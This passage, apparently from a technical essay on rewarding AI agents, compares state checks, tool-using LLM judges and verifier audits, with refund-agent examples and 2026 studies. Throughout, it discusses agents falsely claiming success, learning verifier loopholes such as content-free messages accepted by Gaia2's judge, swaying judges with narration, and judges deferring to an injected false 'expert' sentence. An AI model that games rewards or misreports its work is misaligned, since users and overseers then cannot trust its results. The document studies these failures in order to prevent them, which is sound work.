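A small sample is enough to estimate the share of true claims. If 32 of 40 randomly chosen claims are true, a 95% interval runs from about 68% to 92%, well above the 50% at which the claim stops being worth rewarding. If only 12 are true, the interval is about 16% to 44%. The tester should also check the claims in a separate batch of the highest-scoring responses, because any errors that training has exploited will probably be most common there. The tester shouldn't pool the two batches, since the second is a poor guide to the average claim.

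A language-model judge is a poor substitute for the independent check when the two versions of a system are close in quality, as successive versions in a training run often are. In GAUGE, the main supervisor-style judge, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the less successful agent in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, compared with 0.9% of the other pairs. The 31% figure is uncertain (its 95% interval is 12% to 50%). Averaging four judges gave the same rate because they tended to make the same mistakes. GAUGE recommends repeating the check against verified outcomes whenever the judge, the simulated customer or the set of agents changes, rather than at fixed intervals.

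Suppose the retest finds that only 30% of refund claims are true. Refitting the text-only reward model to the new outcomes would lower the claim's score to −0.4, below the 0 for admitting failure. Further training would then push the agent to report failure every time, even to the 300 customers who had received their refunds. To reward only the true claims, the reward must depend on an input that differs between true and false ones.

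## Scoring the state of the environment instead of the report

The refunds table differs between a customer who got the $245 back and one who didn't, so a program that reads the table can reward only the true claim. Such a program is a state check. Developers usually run it on a test copy of the company's system, which they can restore to the same starting point before every attempt. For the refund task, it could work as follows:

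1. Restore the test database and save a snapshot. The customer has a paid order for $245, and the refunds table has no row for it.
2. Let the agent talk to the customer and call its tools until it finishes or reaches a step limit.
3. Read the database again, without going through the agent.
4. Look for the required change, which is exactly one new row in the refunds table, with the right order, amount and card and the status "succeeded".
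5. Compare everything else with the snapshot. Apart from logs and timestamps, nothing may have changed.
6. Return 1 if the required change is there and nothing else has changed. Otherwise return 0.

The snapshot is needed because the final state doesn't show what the agent did. If the company had already refunded the order last week, a program that read only the final state would find a refund and reward an agent that had done nothing. Four possible runs show how the check works:

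| What the agent did | Required change | Other changes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued the refund | Present | None | 1 |
| Only claimed to have issued it | Absent | None | 0 |
| Issued it twice | Absent (two new rows) | None | 0 |
| Issued it and canceled another order | Present | One canceled order | 0 |

### What the wider input makes testable

A text-only reward model had to give both versions of the same-text pair the same reward, but the state check gives them 1 and 0. The developers made the feature testable by adding the database snapshots d(w) to the reward's input, which had been only the text t(w). The texts still match, but d(w₁) and d(w₂) differ, so the rewards can differ too.

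The state check in the example doesn't read the agent's message at all, so it can't respond to differences in wording:

| | Text-only reward model | State check |
|---|---|---|
| Refund exists, agent claims it | 1.2 | 1 |
| Refund exists, agent says it can't issue one | 0.2 | 1 |
| Refund is missing, agent claims it | 1.2 | 0 |
| Refund is missing, agent says it can't issue one | 0.2 | 0 |

This check removes the reward for false claims but doesn't penalize them, so an agent that has failed gets 0 whether it lies or admits the failure. Developers who want honest reports also have to compare the message with the state, for example by giving −1 to a claim that the database contradicts.

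The argument about identical inputs still holds when the input includes the database as well as the text. Two cases that match in both get the same reward, even if the bank paid one customer and rejected the transfer to the other.

### Choosing what to compare

The strictest design requires an exact match. The developers specify the complete final database, perhaps by running the correct tool calls on a fresh copy, and treat any difference as a failure. This catches unwanted changes that nobody anticipated. It also fails an agent that adds a harmless note to the customer's file, so it suits tasks with only one acceptable result.

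Unit tests check only selected facts about the environment. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses them for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with an average of 6.9 checks per task. For each application, a program reads the underlying data through the most reliable channel, such as a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or the saved file. In one task, the agent arranges a piano piece for four instruments and has to put staccato marks on the four cello notes in the last measure "and nowhere else". One test checks for the marks in that measure, and another checks that the whole score contains exactly four. The second test is there to catch unwanted changes, but someone has to think of each test of this kind. If no test checks the tempo, the agent can change it without penalty.

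Tests also allow partial credit. In OpenComputer, the reward is the fraction of checks that pass. The best agent, GPT-5.4, fully completed 68.3% of the tasks but had an average reward of 88.4%, so its failed attempts must have earned about 63% on average. Partial credit gives a weak agent something to learn from, but it can also reward an agent for doing nothing. Suppose a refund task has one check for the refund and four checks that other records are unchanged. An agent that never calls a tool passes four of the five and gets 0.8. The developers could avoid this by giving no points for those four checks but requiring them to pass before the agent earns any reward.

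If the product is software, the check can run it. For a bug fix, developers typically use tests that fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code, along with older tests that must keep passing. Running the program shows what it does rather than what the agent says it does, but only for the inputs the tests cover.

A reward can also combine the final state with the steps that led to it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, train agents on simulated services with the formula

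R = α · R_traj + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length.

R_traj measures how well the agent's tool calls match a reference solution, R_state measures whether the final databases are equivalent, and P_length measures how unnecessarily long the sequence of calls is. The weights α and γ are set by hand. Xu and colleagues argue that neither kind of match is enough on its own. Two lookups may work equally well in either order, so comparing calls alone can penalize a correct solution. Comparing states alone fails when the task shouldn't change anything. If a customer only asks whether a refund has gone through, an agent that invents an answer still leaves the database in the correct state.

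Suppose the reference solution for the $245 is to look up the customer, look up the order and issue the refund. Let R_traj be the share of these calls that the agent makes (a simplification), with α = 0.5 and no length penalty:

| What the agent did | R_traj | R_state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refund without looking up the customer | 0.67 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Both lookups, then a false claim | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
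| No calls, then a false claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss of 0.17 for skipping the customer lookup is reasonable if the lookup protects against fraud, but a mistake if it was unnecessary. Because the score rewards progress, the false claim after two lookups earns 0.33, the same as an honest admission would earn after those lookups.

Xu and colleagues trained agents with five values of α and tested them on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls. The best result, 41.4%, came from α = 0.5, and scoring only the state or only the calls did worse. This supports mixing the two, although the best weight probably depends on how many of the tasks change the database and how many ways there are to solve them.

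### Letting a language model decide with the state in hand

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge but gives it evidence from the database. Its system, Agent World Model, generated 1,000 simulated services, each with its own database and tools. For each task, the system also wrote a program that compares the database before and after the run and lists the relevant changes. GPT-5 reads this list along with the trajectory and chooses one of four verdicts. The reward is 1 for "completed", 0.1 for "partially completed", and 0 for an agent error or an environment error.

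They chose this design because faults in generated environments can cause a rigid check to fail the agent wrongly. In one run, the agent had to create a routine. The database did not change, so a program looking for a change would have reported failure. The trajectory showed that the request had succeeded without requiring a change, and the judge accepted it. In another run, a tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the duplicate. Its calls succeeded, so a judge that read only the trajectory could have accepted the result, but the database comparison showed that the intended event was unchanged.

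The researchers trained agents of three sizes with each kind of reward and tested them on two benchmarks of tool use, among others. The scores are percentages:

| Agent's parameters | Benchmark | Judge with trajectory only | Code only | Judge with state evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | BFCLv3 | 51.92 | 55.66 | 64.50 |
| 4 billion | tau2-bench | 15.65 | 14.93 | 22.57 |
| 8 billion | BFCLv3 | 55.46 | 60.00 | 65.94 |
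| 8 billion | tau2-bench | 26.44 | 29.59 | 33.45 |
| 14 billion | BFCLv3 | 65.44 | 65.04 | 70.18 |
| 14 billion | tau2-bench | 31.03 | 29.50 | 39.03 |

The combined reward gave the best agent in every row. The judge alone did better than the code alone in three rows and worse in three. These scores measure the trained agents, so they show which reward was more useful for training rather than which gave more correct verdicts. The code-only reward gave no partial credit, which may explain some of its disadvantage.

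A judge that reads the trajectory also reads the agent's account of its work. In the case of the routine, the judge was right to use the trajectory to overrule the apparent failure in the database comparison. But a trained agent might learn to write accounts that make any unchanged database look harmless, and *Gaming the Judge* shows that narration alone can raise judges' false positive rate. Developers can reduce this risk by letting the judge overrule the database comparison only on the basis of tool outputs.

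### When only part of the task has a state to check

Some tasks require both correct records and good writing. *Learning What to Change* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied tutoring agents that keep a student's files, exercise history and learner profile between sessions. In one task, a student asked for an explanation of conditional probability and a handout. The agent saved an accurate handout, which a judge gave full marks. But the agent then logged a learning event, which automatically updated the student's profile even though the student hadn't submitted any work.

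Before training, Qwen3.8-27B passed the judge's content assessment in 169 of 180 attempts, but 77 of those 169 failed the checks on records or on the order of steps. A rule about individual tool calls wouldn't have been enough to catch these errors. Logging a learning event is correct after a student submits new work, wrong after only an explanation, and a duplicate if the attempt is already on file. A checker therefore needs the request, the earlier state and the sequence of calls.

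The researchers' system saves the state before the run, after every tool call and at the end, so it also catches a forbidden edit that the agent later reverses. The reward is

R = (1 − C)(0.35T + 0.35P + 0.30J).

T is the share of required tool effects the agent achieved, such as reading the source and saving the file. P is the share of ordering rules it followed, such as asking about the student's goal before saving a study plan. J is a language model's rating of the teaching from 0 to 1, with half the weight on correctness and the rest on completeness, grounding in the sources and clarity. The judge has to cite evidence from the saved files and tool outputs rather than rely on the agent's claims. C is 1 if the agent made a forbidden change, such as an unsupported edit to the learner profile, and 0 otherwise.

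An agent with T = 1, P = 0.5 and J = 0.9 scores 0.795, but a single forbidden change would reduce its score to 0. The formula thus gives partial credit for incomplete work, but an agent that corrupts the record scores 0 however well it teaches.

Training with this reward raised the weighted rate of full success from 51.5% to 80.7%. The share of attempts with acceptable content stayed at 93.9%, so the gain came almost entirely from better handling of records and order. Success at explanation tasks rose from 13 of 30 attempts to all 30, because the agent learned to leave the profile unchanged. Success at diagnostic tasks, which required selective updates to the profile, stayed at 12 of 30. On two small groups of tasks that required changes to a profile or a schedule, success fell from 6 of 6 to 4 of 6 in each, which suggests that the agent became a little too cautious.

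The test tasks were new, but their tools were the same as in training and their checks were similar, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other systems. Wang, Su and colleagues trained only one model with the full reward and didn't remove its parts one at a time, so the results don't show how much the forbidden-change rule contributed.

### Comparing state checks with judges

Wei and colleagues compared a programmed verifier with a language-model judge by having people assess completed runs of 120 OpenComputer tasks. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the most relevant steps, then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request more. The verifier and the judge used the same checklist.

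| | Programmed verifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on whole tasks | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Agreement on checklist items | 97.3% | 92.2% |

A task succeeds only if every item passes, so one wrong item can reverse the verdict. This helps explain how a gap of 5 percentage points on items became a gap of 15 on tasks.

The judge mostly had trouble with details that screenshots don't show clearly. In one spreadsheet, an agent had typed "alpha beta" into one cell instead of putting the words into adjacent cells. The sheet looked almost right, but a program can read the exact contents of each cell from the workbook. In tasks that use a terminal, the decisive error message may have scrolled off the screen. The results therefore depend as much on what each evaluator was given as on the evaluator itself, and a judge that could open the workbook might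 have done much better.

The result depends on how much Wei and colleagues had debugged the verifier they built. It agreed with people 85.2% of the time before an automatic repair procedure, so repairs account for about 9 of the 15 points by which it beat the judge. The procedure looked for disagreements between the verifier and a language model. In one photo-editing task, the agent had tagged three images correctly, but the verifier looked for the tags in the wrong database file and counted the failed query as a missing tag. The procedure found disagreements in 159 of 450 simple test runs, traced 76 of them to the verifier and repaired 68. The judge therefore helped find faults in the verifier, even though its own verdicts were less accurate.

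The task selection also favored the verifier. The researchers excluded 17 tasks with requirements that code couldn't fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes. A judge that looks at the picture may do better on those tasks. Because everyone used the same checklist, the agreement rates don't show whether it covered everything a user would want.

In software repair, evaluators that run code and evaluators that read about it make different errors. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) compared the two as ways to choose among several attempted fixes for the same bug. The paper's agent made 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the problems, while at least one of the 26 was correct for 64.4%, which is the score a perfect evaluator would have reached by choosing among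 them.

One verifier ran tests. It discarded attempts that broke more of the existing tests than others did, then ranked the rest by how many newly written tests they passed. A separate agent wrote the new tests after examining the project. The other verifier read the problem, the trajectory and the final change to the code without running anything. It was a language model trained to answer YES or NO to whether the attempt was correct, with the score

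s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

Each verifier alone reached only about 42–43%, even with more attempts to choose from. Combining them gave 51%, just over half of the possible improvement over a single attempt.

The test-based verifier often couldn't separate good attempts from bad ones, because both could pass the same tests. The reading verifier distinguished between attempts more finely, but style and the agent's stated reasoning could influence it more than the code did. Suppose six of the 26 attempts pass every test and three of those are correct. A random choice among the six is right half the time. The reading verifier may improve on that, and the tests have already excluded any attempt that reads well but fails a test. The agents are from early 2025 and score well below current ones, but the reason for combining the two verifiers still applies whenever attempts tie on the tests.

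### A database row is also a description

Arguably, a state check only replaces one description with another. The row in the refunds table can be marked "refunded" even though no money arrives, perhaps because the customer closed the card and the bank returned the payment. The program then gives a reward of 1 for a refund the customer never got, just as the text-only model gave a high score to a false sentence.

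The objection is correct about the logic, since any reward computed from a record can respond only to what the record contains. But records differ in who writes them, whether the scored system can alter them, and how many steps separate them from the outcome. For the refund, the possible evidence includes:

| Evidence | Who writes it | Can the agent alter it? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
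| Agent's message | The agent | Yes, freely | The agent may never have requested a refund |
| Refund tool's reply | The refund software | Not the reply itself | The software may have accepted the request without completing it |
| Row in the refunds table | The company's database software | Only with write access | The bank may reject the payment |
| Settlement report | The payment company | No | The bank may return the payment |
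| Customer's bank statement | The bank | No | Very little |

Structured data can still be just an agent's description of what happened. The status field in AppWorld held only the agents' own claims, and most of its "success" entries were false. A tutoring agent that marks a topic as mastered in a student's profile has also written a description, so the checker in *Learning What to Change* looks for a submission by the student to support the entry.

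Evidence from another party is harder for the agent to fake, which may be why false successes made up only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where the customer could inspect the phone. But a refund agent with write access to the refunds table could add the row without sending a payment. The developers could prevent this by giving the agent access only to the refund tool and running the check from an account the agent can't use.

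The best evidence for training is a record that is close to the outcome, that arrives in time, and that the agent can't alter. A bank statement is close to the outcome but may take days, and a simulated company has no bank. In a simulation, the row is the last step, so training can teach the agent to produce correct rows. Whether those rows lead to payments in the real company depends on software that the agent never used in training.

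Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues gave an early formal account of this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They distinguish a state's true reward from the reward the learning system observes, which a faulty sensor, a software bug or the system's own interference can corrupt. A system that maximizes observed reward may prefer a state where that reward is high but the true reward is low. They show that without assumptions about where corruption can occur, no learning method can be sure of doing well. One remedy they examine is to get information about a state's reward from other sources, so that the system doesn't rely only on what it observes in a state that may be corrupted. Developers of the refund agent could do this by checking the refunds table against the payment company's report for a sample of orders.

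### Outcomes with no state to inspect

Sometimes no suitable record exists. Suppose the customer asks the agent whether to use the $245 to pay off debt or keep it for emergencies. A program can later confirm that he paid off the debt, but not whether the advice helped him. That may depend on whether he loses his job or needs a new boiler over the next year, and no database records what would have happened if he had chosen differently. The developers could ask him, but his answer would be another description, and it would come long after training had ended.

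The tutoring study has a similar gap. One task asks for a three-day plan for a student who wants to learn to tell histograms from bar charts and has 35 minutes a day. A program can check that the agent asked about the student's goal and time before saving the plan, and that it created no unwanted reminders. A judge can rate whether the plan suits the student. Neither shows whether the student can tell the charts apart a month later. The learners in the study were scripted, and Wang, Su and colleagues note that measuring long-term learning would require following real students over time. A quiz the next day would give a result sooner, but it would measure what the student remembers overnight. The reward for long-term benefit still has to come from judging the written plan.

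## Testing state checks and judges that use tools

A state check can respond only to the parts of the environment it inspects. Suppose a developer writes a check that compares a refund's order number and amount, but forgets to include the card. The check gives the same reward whether the refund goes to the customer's card or a stranger's, just as a reward model gives two identical texts the same reward.

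A check that reads only the final state also misses the steps the agent took to reach it. Company policy may require the agent to confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund. An agent that skips this step leaves the same row in the refunds table as one that completes it.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much such omissions matter on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They ran three agents four times on each airline and retail task. They counted a success only if the agent also followed policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered direct questions. GPT-5 judged whether the agent met these six requirements, using the policy, the task's correct solution and the full transcript.

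| Agent and domain | Success by the benchmark's check | Success with compliant conduct | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

Under the stricter standard, which also counts conduct, GPT-5 in retail loses the smallest share of its successes and Mistral in airline loses the largest. Mistral beats Kimi in retail on the benchmark's check but falls behind it under the stricter standard.

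Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and agreed with it in about 94% to 95% of cases. That review doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed, so the true losses may be larger. But the standard is severe, because a single misstatement about policy disqualifies a run just as an unauthorized payment does. A developer might reasonably treat the two differently.

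### Minimal pairs of states

A tester can look for gaps in a check with pairs of states, much as minimal pairs of texts reveal what moves a reward model's score. States have an advantage here. A tester rarely knows what score a text should get, but the task specification usually settles whether a state should pass. The procedure is:

1. List every requirement of the task, including what the agent must leave unchanged.
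2. Run the check on the untouched starting state. It should return 0.
3. Complete the task correctly with the ordinary tools, then run the check. It should return 1.
4. Copy the correct final state, break one requirement and run the check again. It should return 0. Repeat this for each requirement, always from a fresh copy.
5. Copy the correct final state, change something that the task leaves open and run the check. It should return 1.

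Here are invented results for the check that forgets the card:

| Change to the correct final state | Right verdict | Check's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Accept |
| Refund row removed | Reject | Reject |
| Amount is $24.50 | Reject | Reject |
| Refund is for a different order | Reject | Reject |
| Refund goes to another customer's card | Reject | Accept (wrong) |
| Status is "pending" | Reject | Reject |
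| Second refund row added | Reject | Reject |
| Unrelated order canceled | Reject | Reject |
| Refund has a different reference number | Accept | Accept |
| Refund is ten minutes later | Accept | Accept |
| Agent's note added to the customer's file | Accept | Reject (wrong) |

The check has two faults. It accepts a refund to the wrong card because it never compares cards, and it rejects a correct refund if the agent also adds a note, because it treats any other change as damage. A tester who tried only broken states would have missed the second fault and would have given a perfect score to a check that rejects everything.

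Each broken state should have only one fault, because any single fault is enough for a check to reject the state. If the wrong-card refund also had the status "pending", the check would reject it for the status, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the check compares cards. Editing the database by hand can introduce a second fault by accident. For instance, deleting the refund row may leave the order marked as refunded, so the state breaks two requirements. Producing the faulty state with the agent's own tools is safer, where those tools allow it.

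Testing from only one correct state can also mislead, because a check written around one solution will probably accept that solution and small variations on it. The tester should repeat the procedure from a correct state reached by another route, such as a refund that the agent issues after correcting an error in the order.

These tests find faults but don't measure how often those faults affect results. The check accepted one of seven wrong states, but the tester chose those states, so this doesn't mean that the check accepts 14% of failures. How serious the card fault is depends on how often agents refund the wrong card.

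### How Gaia2 tested its verifier

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, used a version of this procedure that alters actions instead of final states. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which agents operate a simulated phone with apps for email, calendars, taxis and shopping. For each task, human annotators wrote the shortest sequence of state-changing actions that completes it. The verifier tries to match each of these reference actions to one of the agent's:

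- Identifiers must match exactly, so a reply has to go to the right email.
- A language model compares free text, such as the body of the reply.
- An action must come after any action it depends on, but independent actions can come in any order.
- If the task sets a time, the action must fall within a window around it.

The agent can look things up as often as it likes, since the verifier ignores actions that only read.

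This design distinguishes an agent that creates a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it from one that gets it right the first time. A comparison of final states would miss the difference because both agents end in the same state. But the design is also stricter about what counts as a correct solution. If the reference sends a message in one app and the agent sends it in another, the verifier fails the agent, even though the user may not care which app it used.

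Froger and colleagues tested the verifier by altering the reference actions in ways that should either keep them correct or make them incorrect. They then checked whether the verifier accepted or rejected each version as it should. These tests are quick enough to rerun after every change to the verifier. But as the researchers acknowledge, the tests catch only behavior that someone anticipated, and the altered sequences may not resemble what agents really do.

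The researchers therefore also labeled 450 real runs by hand. They compared their verifier with a simpler one, a language model that received all the agent's actions and the criteria in one prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B.

| | Gaia2's verifier | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Precision (share of accepted runs that were correct) | 0.99 | 0.53 |
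| Recall (share of correct runs that it accepted) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Failures accepted (derived) | About 0.5% | About a third |
| Successes rejected (derived) | 5% | 17% |

The last two rows follow from the others, which imply that about a third of the 450 runs were correct. Since the model was the same, the large gap must come from how the verifier used it. The verifier applied fixed rules wherever they could settle the matter and used the model to answer narrow questions about the rest. The 0.5% corresponds to only one or two runs out of about 300 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be 2%.

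### The defects in one set of verifiers

Even careful developers can get many checks wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents ReviveBench, a benchmark in which coding agents repair software that no longer runs or write engineering software from a specification. Hidden programs grade the results on 23 tasks. While building and auditing these programs, the researchers found 28 defects, of which 24 made the programs reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the agent.

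Some thresholds required a smaller numerical error than the specified method could achieve. Running the reference solution through the verifier didn't reveal this, because the reference and the grading formula could share the same assumptions. The researchers found four such thresholds by solving every case exactly as the specification prescribed and recording the error.

Agreement among agents exposed other defects. Three models independently produced the same foreign-currency figures, which contradicted the reference answer. The reference included a scale factor that the specification never defined. But agreement doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. In another case, four submissions agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that generated the task had repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring it, while the grading program had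 measured the unrepaired shape. The fault was still in the grading, but a developer who trusted the majority would have changed the reference instead.

A related problem arises when developers generate the expected answers with their own reference program and then test the verifier on that program. The program's output will match the expected answers even if the program is wrong. Liu and colleagues found one such error, a delay of one step in a simulated industrial controller, only after three language models produced identical logs that differed from the reference. Their remedy is to work out at least one expected answer by hand.

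The two false positives are more worrying. One came from a rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of cases. Passing 12 of the 13 circuit designs was enough, so an agent could get full marks for software that produced a provably wrong circuit. The other came from a fluid-dynamics task, where the verifier took one diagnostic value from the submitted program's own report. A 134-line program that simulated nothing passed every check after the researchers renamed one of its output fields. What looked like a state check relied partly on a description. Other checks in the suite recomputed such values from the submitted files, which is the better design.

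The three strongest agents had written real fluid solvers. But the task didn't require one, so their scores weren't evidence of that ability, and the researchers withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the paper.

The ratio of 24 to 2 doesn't show that verifiers are usually too strict. People are more likely to investigate a failed run than a wrongly accepted one, which looks like any other success. For a fair count, testers should examine a random sample of acceptances as closely as rejections.

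### From error rates to rewards

Two numbers summarize how often a check is wrong. The false-positive rate a is the share of failures that it accepts, and the false-negative rate b is the share of successes that it rejects. If a share p of the agent's attempts truly succeed, the check accepts (1 − b)p of all attempts correctly and a(1 − p) wrongly, so

expected reward = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p.

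Suppose a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and p = 0.4. Out of 100 attempts, the check accepts 32 of the 40 successes and 6 of the 60 failures. The expected reward is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.38.

This is close to the true success rate of 0.40, but only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. About 16% of the rewards went to failures, and a fifth of the successes got nothing. An average that looks right is therefore weak evidence that a check is sound. A tester who has measured a and b can rearrange the formula to estimate the true success rate from the average reward:

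p = (average reward − a) / (1 − a − b) = (0.38 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.4.

False positives matter most on hard tasks. If only 2% of attempts succeed, the same check gives an average reward of 0.114, and 86% of its rewards go to failed attempts. Testers should therefore report error rates separately for easy and hard tasks.

Many current training methods reward an attempt by how far its score exceeds the average for other attempts at the same prompt. Subtracting that average cancels the constant a and leaves the difference between success and failure, which the errors shrink from 1 to 1 − a − b. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, explains what theory predicts from this factor. If it is positive, the agent still learns, but more slowly. If it is zero, the reward carries no information about success, and if it is negative, training favors failure.

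Experiments in code generation mostly agree with the prediction, but the kind of error also matters. When the factor was 0.3, an agent trained with a verifier that made mostly false negative errors scored 16.0, and one trained with a verifier that made mostly false positive errors scored 14.6. An agent trained with a correct verifier scored 20.8.

### Why the rates may change during training

Real checks are more likely to accept some failures than others, but the formula assumes that a check is equally likely to accept every failure. For example, the refund check with the missing card comparison accepts every wrong-card refund and rejects the other failures in its table. If one failure in ten is a wrong-card refund, then a = 0.1 on average, even though each failure has either a 100% or a 0% chance of passing.

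Training can change the mix. A wrong-card refund earns 1 and other failures earn 0, so the agent may come to make only that mistake. Suppose it does, while the check still rejects a fifth of correct refunds because of the notes:

| | a | b | True success | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 0.2 | 40% | 0.38 |
| Every failure is a wrong-card refund | 1 | 0.2 | 40% | 0.92 |
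| Every failure is a wrong-card refund, and fewer attempts succeed | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.96 |

The factor 1 − a − b is now −0.2, so the expected reward rises as the agent gets worse. The agent might also learn to stop adding notes, which would bring b to 0. Correct and wrong-card refunds would then both earn 1, so the reward would no longer favor either.

False-positive rates can change even without such a clear loophole. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. A false-positive rate measured on an early version of an agent may therefore be far too low for a later, stronger version.

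### How much noise training tolerates

The 2026 evidence on tolerance looks contradictory until we separate errors that occur at random from errors that an agent can learn to cause.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. For each group of attempts at one exercise, they reversed all the test results with a chosen probability, the noise level. They then measured the trained model with the correct tests. It scored 0.890 when trained without noise. It stayed within 1 percentage point of this with up to 20% noise and lost about 2 points with 30%, but performance dropped substantially from 40% upward.

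The formula helps explain this. If the probability of a reversal is e, then a = b = e, and the factor is 1 − 2e. At 20% noise, the average signal keeps the right direction and 60% of its strength, but at 50% it falls to zero. A reversal also changes the sign of the differences between attempts across the whole group, but not their size. Over many exercises, the correct groups outweigh the reversed ones.

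Other patterns of noise lowered scores more. With 10% noise, reversing whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, compared with 0.900 without noise. Reversing each test result independently gave 0.854. When language models predicted the test results instead, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Several of these comparisons rest on one or two training runs. Even in the main experiment, the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues don't claim a general threshold.

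Results for other models support that caution. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions.

The noise in Plesner's experiments changes each time an exercise comes up in training, so no particular wrong program is rewarded repeatedly, whereas a faulty state check makes the same mistake every time. In a controlled arithmetic experiment described in the survey, a verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word. The trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct verifier. When the loophole worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. Random errors and learnable errors can therefore start at the same rate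 but affect training very differently.

### A test suite with real gaps

The word in the arithmetic experiment was an artificial fault, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied faults that already existed. The original MBPP tests accept some wrong programs because there are only about three tests per exercise. An extended version has about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, separately with each set of tests as the reward, using the same 250 exercises, five random seeds and 400 training steps. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before the relevant data existed.

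With the original tests, 8.82% of rewarded attempts were false positives, meaning they passed those tests but failed the extended ones. (The paper also gives averages of 14.5% to 15.2% for a share it defines the same way, so the exact rate is uncertain.) But the extended tests have faults too, so failing them doesn't prove that a program is wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives and confirmed that 1,342 were wrong programs, or 47.57%, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. Most of the others failed because of faulty extended tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits.

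The share of confirmed wrong programs in the audit depended heavily on the rules. It fell from 68.84% under an early version to 59.91%, and then to 47.57% after more exceptions were added. This part of the analysis was exploratory, not preregistered. For two other model families, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%.

Despite these false rewards, the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 percentage points below the other model on new exercises graded with the extended tests. The preregistered analysis put the gap below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. But during training, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward, so a developer who looked only at the training reward would have greatly overestimated the model's progress.

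Zhang attributes the extra reward to selection rather than learning. On this reading, the model already wrote these wrong programs before training, and the weak tests simply accepted them. Three findings support it:

- The share of false positives was at its long-run level from the start of training and didn't grow.
- For 9 of the 11 most persistent kinds of error, untrained models produced the same wrong output at least as often among the attempts that the weak tests wrongly accepted.
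- In the largest group of confirmed errors, all 55 programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick.

The selection interpretation is also exploratory. A preregistered extension to 800 steps found no growth, but it had enough data to rule out a modest increase in only one of the two families tested. The models were small, and larger ones might find and repeat errors that these did not. Froger and colleagues did see learned exploitation when they used an early version of Gaia2's verifier as a reward. The agent learned to send messages that had no useful content but that the verifier's language model accepted. Adding a general check on message style stopped this.

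Zhang's study also describes an audit that takes little compute and can be run before training. For each exercise, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. This share predicted where false rewards would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Developers of the refund agent could do the same by running the untrained agent several times on each task and comparing the accepted runs with a more thorough check or a human review. They should repeat this audit as training proceeds.

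### Judges that can look but defer

A tool-using judge may detect a wrong card even though nobody wrote a rule about cards. But the judge also reads text about the run, and it can give that text more weight than the evidence it collects.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as judges that use tools: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, and the open-weight models Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The judges assessed agents' work in five datasets covering databases, files, web research, terminal tasks and software repair. They had each agent's full trajectory and tools to inspect the finished environment. Separate programs supplied the correct verdicts.

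Each judge assessed a run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with only one change, an added sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion. That sentence was false whenever the judge's original verdict was right.

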